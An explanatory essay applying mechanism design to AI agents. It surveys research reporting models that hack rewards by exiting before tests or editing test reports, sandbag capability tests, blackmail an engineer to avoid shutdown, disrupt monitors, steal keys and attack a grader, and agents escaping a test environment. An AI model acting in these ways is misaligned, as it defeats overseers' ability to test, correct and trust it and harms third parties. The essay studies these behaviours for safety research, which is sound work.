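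An auditor that stays silent creates another problem, because without tests nobody learns what it missed. Agarwal and colleagues propose that the judge review every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest, without the models knowing which. Their proposal would penalise both models for a fault found this way. They compare this with a result by the economist David Rahman, who showed that occasional deliberate violations can keep a monitor honest. The proposal partly answers Hurwicz's question about who guards the guardians, but it still depends entirely on the judge. Rare reviews also make estimates unreliable, because if the judge reviews 1% of the unflagged answers, each one it reviews has to represent 100.

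*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) proves that rare random audits can deter every type of agent if evidence of misconduct survives, agents cannot learn beforehand what will be audited, and penalties can exceed the loss of the task's reward. The coding experiment met the first condition because the evidence was the program the solver submitted.

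The theory also assumes that the solver and the auditor do not collude. In the mixed equilibrium, both have an average payoff of zero. If they colluded, with the solver always cheating and the auditor never inspecting, the solver would gain g each time and the auditor would still get zero. An auditor pursuing its own payoff would break this arrangement, because it could gain R − c by inspecting. Becker and George Stigler proposed in 1974 to reward law enforcers well enough that collusion would not be worthwhile. But higher rewards don't help if the auditor cannot see the fault, and two copies of one model may well share blind spots. Agarwal and colleagues also trained the solver with a smaller auditor of 3 billion weights and still got a positive average value, 0.17. They acknowledge that this does not establish robustness to collusion.

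### Behaviour that nobody can check

Elad Hazan, one of the four researchers, has argued that designing incentives is a more fundamental problem than giving models good values. In an online discussion, a critic replied that many methods already work when a sound procedure, even a resource-intensive one, can settle who was right. Hazan answered that moral character is a product of social pressure and evolution, and asked whether the critic thought shaping it explicitly was the only way. The critic said that training could itself count as shaping character. But anyone who wants good behaviour where nobody can check it has to ask how a model generalises from the cases that somebody did check.

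The critic's point seems right, and Hazan's answer doesn't remove the difficulty. Even if social pressure produced human honesty, we still don't know whether a model that is honest under review stays honest without review. Random review can extend oversight to answers nobody has time to read, but not to answers the judge cannot evaluate.

LiveCodeBench is a small test of generalisation, because the models received no rewards for its problems. The solver still abstained mostly where it would have failed, which is encouraging. But these were programming problems much like those it had trained on, and even this change in the mix upset the balance between answering and abstaining. Agarwal and colleagues recommend further training whenever the tasks change, which requires somebody to judge the new answers. They also advise developers to keep restricting what the models can do in training and in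 use.

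## Incentives that change the participant: the day-care fine and reward hacking

In Becker's account of crime, a heavier fine makes an offence less attractive without changing the offender's preferences. Mechanism design also takes preferences as fixed. There is some evidence that this assumption can fail even for people, and the best-known example is a small fine at day-care centres in Israel.

### A fine for late parents

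Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. The parents' contract didn't mention lateness. After four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine at six centres picked at random. Parents who came ten or more minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

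The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per centre per week.

| Weeks | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, during the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16, during the fine | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose at all six centres that introduced the fine, more than doubled on average, and stayed high after the fine ended. The study covered only ten centres in one part of one city, and the fine was small. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. Many American centres charge more the later a parent is. They seem to have few late parents, though nobody had compared the two systems carefully.

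### A price or a piece of information

One explanation is that the fine changed how parents saw lateness. Before the fine, they may have thought the teacher was doing them a favour and that they shouldn't take advantage of her patience. The fine turned the extra care into a service with a price, and people feel free to buy as much of a service as they like.

The other explanation doesn't involve guilt at all. Parents didn't know how the owner of the centre would react if they were often late. A strict owner might exclude their child, while a mild one would charge a fine at most. An owner who introduced a small fine looked like a mild one, so parents learned that they had little to fear, and they still knew this after the fine had gone. (They may have been wrong, since the researchers had chosen the fine.)

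The two explanations, guilt and fear of exclusion, can produce the same behaviour. Suppose being late is worth 12 shekels to a parent, but the guilt is as bad as losing 15. If a fine of 10 shekels replaces the guilt, the parent will start coming late. The same happens if the fine instead replaces fear of a 1% chance of an exclusion that would cost 1,500 shekels, which is also 15 on average. But only guilt is part of the parent's preferences. If fear was the reason, ordinary theory could have predicted the result, provided the designer knew what the parents believed.

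Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that their data could not rule out either explanation. The first does not on its own explain the last four weeks, when there was no longer a price and guilt should have returned, so they had to add another norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity". They found some support for the first explanation in a different experiment, where they paid people 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. People who could earn an extra 0.10 shekels per correct answer did worse than people who were offered nothing extra. Fear of a hidden penalty can't explain that result, though a tiny payment might also suggest that the task is unimportant.

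### How often incentives displace other motives

Bowles and Polania-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, reviewed fifty experiments on incentives meant to encourage behaviour that benefits others. The incentives often worked less well than they would have on purely selfish people, and sometimes backfired. Economists call this crowding out, because the incentive displaces motives such as altruism or a sense of duty. The opposite, crowding in, also occurred but seemed less common. Researchers probably run such experiments where they already suspect crowding out, so we can't infer from the review how often it happens among incentives in general.

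Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe four ways in which an incentive can affect other motives. It can reveal information about the person who introduced it, as in the second explanation of the day-care results. It can suggest what sort of behaviour is appropriate, as in the first explanation. It can also annoy people who dislike being controlled, or affect how people learn new preferences. The last effect is the most serious for mechanism design, because the participants' preferences then depend on the mechanism.

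Design is still possible. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes argue that well-designed fines and subsidies can limit crowding out or even strengthen other motives, and Bowles and Hwang study which incentives are best when social preferences depend on them in *Social Preferences and Public Economics* (2007). In the example with guilt, a fine of 20 shekels would deter the parent better than no fine. But to set it, the designer has to know how guilt responds to fines of different sizes, which is harder to learn than how much guilt parents feel now. Kranton's 2021 review of Bowles's book *The Moral Economy* quotes his view that "incentives cannot alone provide the foundations of good governance".

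### Does a network come to want its reward?

The parents in Haifa already had preferences before the fine, but a neural network has none until training produces them. Its developer therefore needs to know what kind of preferences a given reward will create.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that a network trained with rewards will not necessarily want rewards. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. If the task is to eat pizza, it would choose the reward over the pizza. But training only strengthens whatever processes in the network led to the rewarded behaviour, and those may be aimed at getting pizza rather than reward. People likewise come to value their friends and interests long before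 they hear that the brain has a reward system. The essay covers only policy-gradient training.

Turner argues that a reward function doesn't describe a network's goals, so nobody can deduce from the definition of reinforcement learning that a network will pursue reward. Turner also predicts that training will not produce networks whose main aim is reward.

Models do often cheat on their tasks, which developers call reward hacking. Turner replies that the term covers two behaviours. One is exploiting a badly specified task, for example by writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. The other is optimising for the reward itself, for example by overwriting the number that records it. Turner thinks nearly all known cases are of the first kind. When Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step towards altering its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000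 trials.

Turner has since withdrawn one of the original arguments, that a network would learn about reward too late in training for reward to become its main goal. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already been trained on text about reward and about AI systems that pursue it. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than in 2022 but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce one unprompted.

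### Signs of reward-seeking

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a change in reward-seeking during training. They took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They further trained one version of each copy on invented articles and textbooks to believe that graders reward one way of writing a loop in Python, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers a different way. They trained a second version of each copy to believe the reverse. If the first version writes loops the way it
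 believes graders reward in 70% of its programs, and the second version writes them that same way in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both authorities would have a gap of about zero.

The gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, but it stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, with no grader. The late copies' honesty also depended much more on the grader. In one test, a model had to promise not to use a tool that it needed for its task. Whether a late copy kept the promise depended heavily on whether it had learned that graders reward honesty or success.

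This evidence doesn't directly contradict Turner, because Højmark and colleagues also count models that please the grader to achieve some other aim. The distinction matters less for assurance, since in both cases good behaviour depends on what the model thinks the grader wants. The effect may not be general, because vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model.

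In a more dramatic case from Anthropic, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's own training tasks that were known to be open to cheating, to see what might happen to a developer that made little effort to prevent it. One of their tests was based on a July 2026 incident in which, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The Claude model had never made an unauthorised attack before training on the 80 tasks, but in this simulation it stole passwords and keys, tried to get the answers through Hugging Face, and attempted to take over the grader.

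The model was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and its written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. This counts against Turner's forecast, though Turner warns that a model may write about reward when it only means doing well. The forecast would fail only if a model chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time, across many kinds of task. Anthropic's model seemed well behaved where there was no clear grader and no reward for misconduct.

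A reward-seeker would in one way be the ideal participant for a mechanism designer, because the designer would know that it wanted the training reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that a reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its current actions, so different copies don't share a goal. The copies would then have less reason to collude, unless the rewards favoured collusion. But the designer would control such a model only where the model expected its actions to be graded. Redwood Research also warns that vastly superhuman reward-seekers could escape human control.

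### Cheating that spread to other tasks

If rewards shape a network's preferences, they may also change behaviour that nobody rewarded. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), using reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks from Anthropic's training on which the models could cheat. Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt this set-up with open models at the UK's AI Security Institute in 2026 and describe it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

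The models could cheat in three ways: by ending the program before the tests ran while signalling success, by returning an object that compared as equal to any answer, or by editing the test report so that failures appeared as passes. The researchers taught some models these tricks through synthetic documents. For others, they described the tricks in the prompt and asked the models not to use them. Training then encouraged cheating, because a program that cheated earned the same reward as a correct one.

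Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to programming contests, where they had a chance, for example, to disrupt a system that monitored them or frame a colleague. Reading the documents alone had not caused this.

Even minor cheating seems to be enough to cause this harm. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, researchers trained models to imitate trivial cheating in low-stakes tasks. The models then cheated at chess, and some talked about subjugating humanity or tried to save a secret copy of their own weights.

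Cheating leads to wider misbehaviour less reliably in other models. Golechha and colleagues tested four open models with between 7 and 120 billion weights. All four learned to cheat in most settings when the prompt described the tricks, but their wider misbehaviour varied a lot. In two runs where the smallest model had learned the tricks from documents, it framed a colleague in 65% and 39% of trials but disrupted the monitor in only 4% and 10%. The largest model showed little increase in misbehaviour when the tricks were in the prompt, and never learned to cheat from documents alone. They suggest that weaker models may not associate cheating with wrongdoing as strongly as Claude does, or that the models simply memorised the tricks because there were only three.

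### The same rewards with a different prompt

MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed the prompt during training to present cheating as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The tasks and rewards stayed the same, and the models still learned to cheat, but the cheating largely stopped spreading to other kinds of misbehaviour.

A rough explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to be the kind of model that does bad things, while one that cheats with permission does not. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly proposes that the unusual prompt ties the cheating to a situation that won't arise in ordinary use, so what the model learns from the faulty rewards has less effect elsewhere.

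The fine in Haifa changed both the cost of being late and what being late meant, so nobody could separate the two effects. MacDiarmid and colleagues kept the rewards fixed, changed only how the training was described, and got models with different dispositions. This is awkward for a designer, because the same mechanism produced different participants.

Later work gives this finding mixed support. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that cheating models trained with such prompts scored about as well on tests of misbehaviour as models that had never learned to cheat. The researchers then tried to get the same benefit by using synthetic documents to teach the model that cheating is compatible with good behaviour. The model kept this belief even in debates and under hostile questioning, but its cheating still spread to other misbehaviour. What the prompt says when the model earns the reward therefore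 seems to matter.

Golechha and colleagues got a less clear result. They trained their smallest model with six versions of the prompt, one run each, and it learned to cheat with all of them. On two of the tests, misbehaviour was highest with inoculation prompts, the opposite of what they would have expected. They later found that one of their training settings tends to limit the spread of misbehaviour, so there was less for any prompt to remove.

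Training on text can change how much a model cheats, even without any reward. In preliminary experiments for *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to cheat but contained no examples of it. The models then cheated more or less than before, depending on the documents.

### Training that passed its own test

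A developer that finds misbehaviour can try to train it away. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this after its Claude 4 models behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. Depending on the dilemma, a model could sabotage research, frame someone for a crime, or blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. Its rate of misbehaviour in the dilemmas fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it down to about 1%. A reward that depended only on whether the AI resisted would have given both kinds of response the same score, although training on the responses with reasons reduced misbehaviour far more.

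However, training on cases so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. As Kutasov and colleagues point out, such training is risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without solving it.

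Other training material generalized better. A set of examples in which the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice was 1/28 the size of the large set of temptations, but it improved the test results as much and gave the best overall result in the audit. In another experiment, documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), together with stories about AI systems behaving well, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

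Most of these experiments trained the model to imitate good responses, without using rewards, though Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. They say that developers need to fix the rewards as well as teach the model good reasons.

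### Twenty models in the same situations

Different models can behave very differently under the same rules, so the rules alone don't determine behaviour. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, shows this by measuring how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. An agent counted as cheating if it deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it.

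For eight of the models, the table gives the average share of runs in which the model cheated. The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
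| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A company that replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash with Gemini 4 Neon could expect about an eighth as much cheating on tasks like these without changing any of its rules. The differences between the models come at least partly from how the developers trained them, so a designer can't treat those differences as given, even if an economist might describe them as different payoffs. They may also reflect ability, since a model that can do the task properly has less need to cheat.

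A low rate in these tests is good news, but it doesn't prove that a model will behave well elsewhere. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it hard for developers to train on them as Anthropic once trained on its dilemmas. Keeping the items private doesn't help if a model behaves well because it suspects a test. The late copies of o3 adjusted their honesty to what they believed the grader wanted. A model like that could score well on Gray Swan's scenarios and still cheat when it thinks nobody is grading.

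## A mechanism for AI agents whose aims and abilities are unknown

The models Gray Swan tested differed so much that a designer writing rules for a new one can't be sure of its aims. In September 2026, Bergemann and colleagues published the fullest attempt so far to extend mechanism design to this situation. They assume the designer doesn't know the agent's aims, abilities or knowledge.

### What an AI agent's type contains

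In an auction, a bidder's type can be as simple as the value it puts on the object. An AI agent's type, as Bergemann and colleagues define it for an agent acting alone, has four parts:

- the actions the agent can carry out
- its payoff from each action in each state of the world
- its beliefs about how likely each state is
- the quality of the information it will get about the state before it acts.

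The state is whatever determines which action is right, such as a patient's disease or the flaw in a program. With several agents, each agent's type also includes its beliefs about the others, and peer scoring uses those beliefs.

The mechanism works in four steps.

1. The agent reports its type.
2. The mechanism recommends a plan, which gives an action for everything the agent might learn.
3. The agent receives its information about the state.
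4. It acts, and receives its own payoff plus a reward.

The theory represents a forbidden action as one with an infinitely negative reward, so it covers permissions as well as training rewards. Reports include almost any behaviour a developer can observe before deployment, such as test scores, interview answers, actions submitted for approval and conduct during a trial period. A model that fails a test on purpose has misreported its type.

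### Abilities that an agent can hide but not fake

Bidders in Vickrey's auction can claim any value, but an agent that claims an ability may have to prove it. A model that can break into a computer can pretend that it can't, but a model without the skill will fail the test. Bergemann and colleagues therefore let an agent imitate only those types whose tests it could pass. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont studied mechanisms with such partly verifiable reports in 1986.

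There is good evidence that models can hide abilities. Bergemann and colleagues cite work in which hidden abilities tended to survive attempts to bring them out. They also cite a study of models that avoided trying certain behaviour during reinforcement learning, so that training had nothing to strengthen. Adding a little random noise to a model may help reveal abilities it is hiding.

Whether models can fake abilities depends on the test. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained coding models that could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, which made them appear to have programming skill they hadn't shown. A model that has memorised the answers would also look more able than it is. The one-sided rule therefore needs tests that an agent can't cheat on.

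The rule also doesn't reveal an agent's aims, because a harmful agent and a harmless one with the same abilities can pass the same tests.

### Honesty and obedience

Myerson's argument for the revelation principle still works here, because an agent that can pass for another type can also send any message that type could have sent. But the designer must make honesty followed by obedience at least as good for the agent as any combination of lying and disobeying. Otherwise, an agent might underperform in a test, receive permissions meant for a weak model, and then use them for something a weak model could not have done.

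To work out what rewards can achieve under this requirement, Bergemann and colleagues generalise a condition called cyclical monotonicity, which Jean-Charles Rochet applied to such problems in 1987. Suppose a developer wants to give broad permissions to a careful model and narrow ones to a reckless model, but can't tell which is which. The table gives the models' payoffs.

| | Broad permissions | Narrow permissions |
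|---|---|---|
| Careful model | 6 | 3 |
| Reckless model | 10 | 2 |

The developer could offer a bonus for choosing narrow permissions. The reckless model will take it only if the bonus is at least 8, but the careful model will take any bonus of more than 3, so the developer can't use a bonus to get only the reckless model to choose narrow permissions.

Cyclical monotonicity shows this without a search for the right bonus. Rewards can support a plan only if no swap raises the total payoff. Under the developer's plan the payoffs total 6 + 2 = 8, but if the models swapped places they would total 3 + 10 = 13. With more types, the total also must not rise under any chain in which each type takes the next one's place and the last takes the first one's. The opposite plan passes the test, and any bonus between 3 and 8 supports it, but it gives broad permissions to the reckless model.

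A difference in ability can solve the problem. If only the careful model can pass a certain test, the developer can reserve broad permissions for models that pass. If only the reckless model can pass it, the developer can pay a bonus of 8 to any model that passes and accepts narrow permissions, and the careful model can't claim it. Either way, one of the two lies becomes impossible, so the cycle no longer matters. The difficult case is two models with equal abilities and different aims.

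Agents also learn something after they report, so a similar condition must hold for how they use their information. A computer can quickly check whether rewards could support a given plan, but finding the best plan may take much longer.

### A reward that cancels a bias

Bergemann and colleagues illustrate the theory with a simple model. Let θ be the right dose of a drug, as a share of some maximum, and suppose every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the agent gives a dose a, the human's loss is (a − θ)². The agent observes θ, but its payoff is −(a − θ − b)², where b is its bias. It therefore chooses θ + b. An agent with a bias of 0.2 gives 0.7 when the right dose is 0.5.

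The designer observes the dose but not θ. (A designer who could observe both would simply reward the right dose.) Suppose it adds a reward of −2ba, which works like a charge of 2b per unit of the drug. The agent now maximises

−(a − θ − b)² − 2ba = −(a − θ)² − 2bθ − b².

Only the first term on the right depends on the dose, so the agent chooses a = θ. It gives every patient the correct dose, although it is still biased and the designer never learns what the correct dose was.

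But the designer has to know b to set the charge. If it uses an estimate e instead, the agent chooses θ + b − e, and the human loses (b − e)². If the designer uses one charge for every type, the best estimate is the average bias, and the expected loss is the variance of b. Without an agent, the designer could give everyone a dose of 0.5, for an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

| Possible biases, equally likely | Loss without a reward | Loss with the best single charge |
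|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for certain | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0 or 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0 or 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

An agent known to have a bias of 0.6 is perfectly useful with the right charge, but an agent equally likely to have no bias or a bias of 0.6 does worse than a fixed dose.

Asking the agent for its bias doesn't help. To correct both types fully, the designer would have to charge the unbiased type nothing and the biased type 1.2 per unit. But the biased type wants to give larger doses, so the charge costs it more than it would cost the unbiased type. If the two types swapped schedules, their total payoff would rise by 2 × 0.6² = 0.72, so no additional payment can make both honest.

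Limits on the dose do help. With a charge based on the average bias of 0.3, the agent behaves as if its bias were either 0.3 or −0.3. If the designer also forbids doses below 0.3 or above 0.7, the average loss falls from 0.09 to 0.054, which is lower than the loss from a fixed dose.

This assumes that the reward counts fully in the agent's payoff. If it counts only half as much as the designer thinks, a reward meant to cancel a known bias removes only half of it. Not knowing how much the reward counts therefore adds uncertainty, even for a designer who knows the bias exactly.

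### Better aims or better understanding

A developer can try to reduce a model's average bias or to learn the bias more precisely. Bergemann and colleagues call the average bias "mean alignment" and measure interpretability by the variance of the designer's beliefs about the bias, where a lower variance means better understanding. If the agent can act freely, the expected loss is the squared average plus the variance, so the two matter equally. With the charge from the last example, only the variance matters.

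The comparison with an auctioneer, who doesn't need to know how bidders think, is therefore only partly a good one. The designer can ignore how the network produces its choices, but the mechanism works less well when the designer knows less about the resulting bias. Research into how networks work internally is one way to reduce that loss.

Bergemann and colleagues study the trade-off for a designer that can't use rewards and can only cap the agent's action. If no possible bias is too large, the best cap is 1 minus the square root of the sum of the squared average bias and the variance of the bias. Reducing either the average bias or the variance allows a looser cap. Each improvement also makes the other more valuable, because a better-aligned agent gets more freedom, and knowing its bias more precisely makes that freedom safer.

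They find, surprisingly, that lower variance in the agent's bias makes the human worse off when the best cap is less than twice the average bias. If the bias is certain to be 0.35, the best cap is 0.65 and the average loss is 0.065. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.55, the best cap is about 0.60 and the average loss is slightly lower, at 0.062, because the cap restrains an agent with the large bias while leaving one with the small bias enough freedom to choose well.

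The comparison is between two training methods, one that always produces the same bias and one whose bias varies, so it doesn't mean that studying a model can be harmful. If a designer using the variable method discovered its agent's bias, it would set the cap at 0.85 or 0.50 accordingly, and the average loss would fall to 0.051.

Caps can still make a developer more willing to deploy models it understands less well. In one example, Bergemann and colleagues consider training methods that reduce the average bias but increase uncertainty. Without a cap, the developer chooses an average bias of about 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.11. With the best cap, it chooses an average of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20.

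### When tests can sort agents

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all make deployment depend on tests of dangerous abilities, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Bergemann and colleagues ask when such tests work on a model that may underperform on purpose. In their example, an agent's ability is the largest action it can take, and each level of ability comes with a known bias. The designer can only cap the agent's action. If the designer knew the agent's ability, it would set the cap at the lower of that ability and 1 minus the bias.

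| | Ability | Bias | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias falls with ability: weaker model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Bias falls with ability: stronger model | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Bias rises with ability: weaker model | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Bias rises with ability: stronger model | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If more capable models are less biased, the stronger model would only get a tighter cap by underperforming. The weaker model can't pass the stronger model's test, and it wouldn't benefit from a looser cap because the largest action it can take is 0.6. Testing then works as well as if the designer had known each model's ability from the start.

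If more capable models are more biased, the stronger model can loosen its cap from 0.6 to 0.8 by hiding what it can do. To prevent this, the designer must never give a higher score a tighter cap. Under that constraint, the designer does just as well by setting one cap for every model and running no tests. If the two models in the table are equally likely, the best common cap is about 0.71, which is too tight for the weaker model and too loose for the stronger one.

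Bias might also rise with ability and then fall again. In that case, the designer has to treat models in a middle range of ability alike, but can still give more freedom to models that prove their ability is beyond that range.

Whether tests can sort agents depends on how their aims vary with their ability, which the mechanism can't reveal. Gray Swan's results are somewhat encouraging, since Gemini 4 Neon cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But although a model proves an ability by solving a hard problem without cheating, its good behaviour may show only that it recognised the test.

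### Agents that correct each other

With several agents, a designer can sometimes achieve what a single charge can't. Suppose two agents each choose an action, and the designer knows that their biases are exact opposites but not how large they are. In this case, the reward that Bergemann and colleagues construct amounts to a penalty for disagreement. If the biases are 0.2 and −0.2 and the penalty is 4.5 times the squared difference between the actions, the agents choose θ + 0.02 and θ − 0.02. A heavier penalty brings them even closer to the right action, θ.

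The construction also works for other pairs of biases, as long as the designer knows the curve relating the two and one bias falls as the other rises. The designer can then work out both biases from how much the agents disagree. Without such knowledge, a penalty on disagreement only makes the agents compromise. If the biases were 0.2 and 0, the agents would settle near θ + 0.1. Two copies of one model with a bias of 0.2 would both choose θ + 0.2 and incur no penalty.

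Another arrangement uses a weak monitor to control a stronger agent. The monitor can't see θ, but it can discover the agent's bias, for example by reading the agent's written reasoning. The monitor may also be biased. Bergemann and colleagues compare three levels of authority: the monitor can approve the agent or replace it with a fixed action, limit the agent's actions, or set its rewards. The table gives the human's expected loss when the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the agent's is either 0.3 or zero.

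| Chance that the agent is biased | Monitor approves or rejects | Monitor sets limits | Monitor sets rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0045 | 0.0057 | 0.0100 |
| 10% | 0.0090 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
| 20% | 0.0180 | 0.0148 | 0.0100 |

A monitor with more authority corrects the agent more precisely, but towards its own goal instead of the human's. It should therefore have more authority when the agent is more likely to be biased, and less when its own bias is larger. If the monitor has the same bias as the agent, as a copy of the same model probably would, it approves everything the agent would choose to do. All three arrangements then give the same result as having no monitor.

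Bergemann and colleagues also find a way to make the monitor serve the human. The designer restricts the monitor to a menu of reward schedules, one for each bias it might report. Each schedule cancels the reported bias but rewards two absurd actions, such as doses of 1.8 and −0.8. The strong agent chooses an absurd action only if the monitor has misreported its bias. A monitor with a moderate bias dislikes that outcome so much that it tells the truth. The designer needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias.

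This solution has the same weakness as Cremer and McLean's bets, because it punishes mistakes as well as lies. If an honest monitor underestimates the agent's bias by 0.05, the agent takes the absurd dose of 1.8 in 5% of cases. The expected loss is then about 0.036, compared with 0.0025 if the designer had relied on the monitor's charge alone.

The scheme for two agents has only one equilibrium, but the theory doesn't in general rule out bad equilibria or collusion, so it doesn't cover cases where a monitor and an agent help each other.

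### Do models choose as if they had preferences?

The theory treats an agent as maximising a payoff, and Bergemann and colleagues offer three ways to understand this. On the literal reading, a model's preferences are whatever training has reinforced. Turner's objection applies to this reading, since the same rewards can reinforce quite different aims. On the metaphorical reading, preferences are only a compact description of stable choices. On the normative reading, coherent agents should maximise a payoff, and market competition may push AI systems towards doing so.

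The metaphorical reading makes the weakest claim about what happens in a network, and experiments can test it. If an agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, no payoff can describe its choices. Someone could also charge it a dollar for each exchange until it was back where it started, three dollars poorer, which economists call a money pump. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts that Paul Samuelson began the study of such tests in 1938. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases fits some well-behaved payoff exactly when it contains no contradictions of a certain kind. Hal Varian, who later wrote about software agents, set out practical tests in 1982.

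In 2023, Chen and colleagues applied these tests to GPT-3.5, a model now mainly of historical interest, by asking it to divide budgets between goods. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes GPT-3.5's consistency as high but imperfect. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. More capable models answered more consistently, and a payoff function described their answers better.

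Those models only stated their preferences, whereas Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models chose between short and long versions of a task, between questions to answer, and between pieces of professional work. More capable models again had fewer cycles in their preferences, and their preferences were stronger. The gap between the most and least popular kinds of question was typically large enough that a model would choose the most popular 97% of the time.

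Some of these preferences matter to a designer. Models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors, and this difference was larger in more capable models. They also strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues see no obvious source in training for several of the preferences they found, such as a dislike of work in real estate. A developer could not have predicted such preferences from the rewards it used.

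Several models' choices also depended strongly on which option came first. Wang and colleagues removed this effect statistically when they estimated the models' preferences among tasks. That is reasonable for measuring average preferences, but a mechanism has to deal with an agent's actual choices, which the order of the options can affect.

Other tests find less consistency. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask a model how likely various facts are and what it would decide, then look for the weighting of different errors that best explains its decisions. Wang and colleagues summarise the result as only moderate coherence. On the blog Economist Writing Every Day, Buchanan and Foster report testing twelve models on investment choices. All twelve were risk-averse to different degrees and rejected options that were worse in every respect,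 but their preferences changed with the experimental prompt. Andrews also describes language models that were exploited by money pumps and by sets of bets that guaranteed a loss, though he adds that such failures can be reduced.

An inconsistent model may have two sets of preferences rather than none. *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) treats an AI system's choices as a mixture of its user's preferences and its own. Suppose half of its choices follow the user's weights for options A, B and C, which are 8, 1 and 1, and half follow its own, which are 1, 1 and 8. It chooses A about 2.3 times as often as B when only those two are available, but 4.5 times as often when C is available too. With a single set of weights, the ratio would stay the same. Suleymanov shows that an observer can usually work out how similar the two sets of preferences are, even from the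 system's choices alone.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that an agent can be rational without fitting the standard theory. For example, an agent that cannot rank two options might still avoid every money pump by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up. The pressure to avoid exploitation may therefore not produce the single, complete payoff that the theory assumes.

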